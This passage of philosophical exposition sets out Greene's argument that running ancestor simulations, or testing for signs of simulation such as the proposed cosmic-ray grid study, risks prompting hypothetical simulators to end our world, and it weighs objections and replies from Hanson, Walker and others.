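Greene's argument differs from Jenkins's in an important way. If simulators stop at a fixed date, or when the technology spreads, we can do little about it. Greene is concerned about simulators who would end our world because we had started running ancestor simulations, which we could avoid. He notes that programmers today usually stop a program that is using up a computer's resources, because restarting it is simpler and safer than altering it while it runs. Altering a simulation could also ruin it for research.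 A historian who wants to know why the First World War broke out needs her variations to obey the real laws of nature. If she changed those laws to stop the simulated people's computers from working, or removed their wish to build them, she could no longer trust the results. (She would have no reason to keep our simulation running after 1920, however, so any researchers simulating us now must be studying something else as well.)

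Greene thinks that scientists should run an experiment only if it is exceedingly unlikely to destroy us. Before physicists started up the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, some people feared that it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. The safety review found no danger, but Greene says that only extreme benefits would have justified even a 0.001% risk of disaster. Ancestor simulations would carry that same risk if there is a 0.1% chance that we are simulated, the lower end of Schwitzgebel's range, and one simulator in a hundred would end our world for running them. The risk would be higher if we are more likely to be simulated.

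One objection is that every new technology adds to the computation our simulators must perform, yet nobody proposes giving up technology. Greene answers that most technology uses a limited and roughly predictable amount, whereas simulations that contain further simulations could multiply without limit. Another objection is that the simulators might move us to a paradise when they end our world. Greene considers this possible but says that, without evidence, we can no more rely on it than on speculative theology. Critics also compare his argument with Pascal's Wager, which recommends belief in God because the reward would be infinite. Greene replies that his argument requires only a large, finite loss and an ordinary estimate of its probability.

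A critic could also say that refusing to run simulations might be dangerous, since simulators might lose interest in a civilization that never built anything new. But the computing power that simulations take is a specific reason to fear that running them would annoy the simulators, and there is no equally good reason to fear that refusing would make them lose interest. Greene's argument is therefore a reasonable ground for caution, though it has little force for anyone sure that we are not simulated. Like Harris's argument, it also does little to protect people simulated only for the war years.

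Greene extends the argument to experiments that look for signs of simulation. In 2012, physicists led by Martin Savage of the University of Washington proposed studying high-energy cosmic rays, whose behaviour might reveal that space is a grid of points, as it would be in a simulation run on a finite computer. Greene compares this to checking whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. If the experiment finds nothing, we learn very little, because better simulators could have hidden the grid. If it finds a grid, people may change their behaviour so much that our history is no longer useful to the simulators, who may then end the simulation, unless they wanted to see how people react to the discovery.

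In another exchange with Hanson, Mark Walker concluded more generally that if simulators end worlds whose inhabitants find out they are simulated, we should act as if we were not. Hanson thought some talk of simulations would be safe, and that too little might even be dangerous if people in the simulators' own past had also discussed the idea.

These experiments are probably much less dangerous than running simulations. Bostrom's simulators can edit a memory or go back a few seconds when something goes wrong. They could make the physicists' instruments give an ordinary reading and leave the rest of history unchanged, so they would have little reason to discard the whole simulation. A correction that small would not remove the computing load of a million simulated wars.
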